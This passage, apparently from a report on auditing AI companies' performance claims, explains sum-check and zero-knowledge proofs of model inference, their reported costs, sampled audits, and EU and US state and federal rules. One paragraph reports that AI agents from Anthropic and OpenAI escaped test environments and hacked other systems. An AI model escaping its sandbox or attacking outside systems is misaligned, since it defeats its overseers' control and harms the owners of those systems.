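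1. The company adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 5x + 2. The auditor tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. The auditor picks a random number, such as x = 4, for which 5x + 2 is 22. The company sends f(4, y), which is 14y + 4. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 4 and 18, which add up to 22.
3. The auditor picks another random number, such as y = 3. The company's last formula gives 46. So does f(4, 3), and the auditor accepts the total.

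If the company had lied about the total, it would have had to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so with random numbers from a very large range, the auditor would almost certainly detect the lie by the last step. A sum of 2^n terms needs only n rounds. In a real proof, the auditor uses the commitment to check the final value without seeing the weights.

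Checking a proof is fast, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the reported costs of several systems:

| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes to process a prompt of 2,048 tokens once |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 174 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second |

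Xia and colleagues warn that the speeds are not directly comparable because the systems use different hardware and levels of security. But at these speeds, a test with 198 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about eight days with DeepProve and ten hours with Attestable. DeepProve's figure is also for a model that is very small by current standards.

An auditor can save time by checking only some of the answers. If a company faked 10% of them, a random sample of 29 would include at least one fake about 95% of the time. The company would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the auditor had picked.

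Another option is to check only part of each calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the values inside the model, after which the auditor checked only the values along selected paths. This takes much less computation but provides weaker evidence than a proof of the whole calculation.

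Zero-knowledge proofs could also make it easier to check published loss figures such as OpenAI's, which come from a private dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how to prove a model's loss on text that the auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text, Xia and colleagues report 131 seconds for the operations the system covers. The company commits to the weights once and can reuse the commitment in later audits.

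The proof covers only the calculation that the company agreed to prove, so it excludes hidden filters and other parts of the service unless the company includes them. Current proof systems also convert the model's numbers to a simpler format first, so the proved version may differ slightly from the one customers use.

### What the law requires

Regulators can demand access that a company would not grant voluntarily. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

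It is less clear how far the EU's power extends to models still in testing. In December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such testing outside the law.

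Three American states have passed laws that apply to large developers. The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe these duties:

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
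| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's and California's, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The California and New York duties in this table cover safety plans and incidents, so a company could meet all of them and still publish a mathematics score that nobody else can reproduce. The Illinois audits could go further, but their value will depend on what the auditors examine and who hires them. An auditor that depends on a developer for next year's contract may hesitate to report a serious fault. A public body could reduce that pressure by assigning the auditors and collecting their fees from the developers.

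The US government also tests models, but the public knows little about how. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. But within weeks, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

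The Trump administration would not release information about an AI testing framework, The Information reported in November 2026 (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Government testers may have better access to closed models than almost any other outsider, but nobody else can use their work to check a company's scores unless the methods and results are published.
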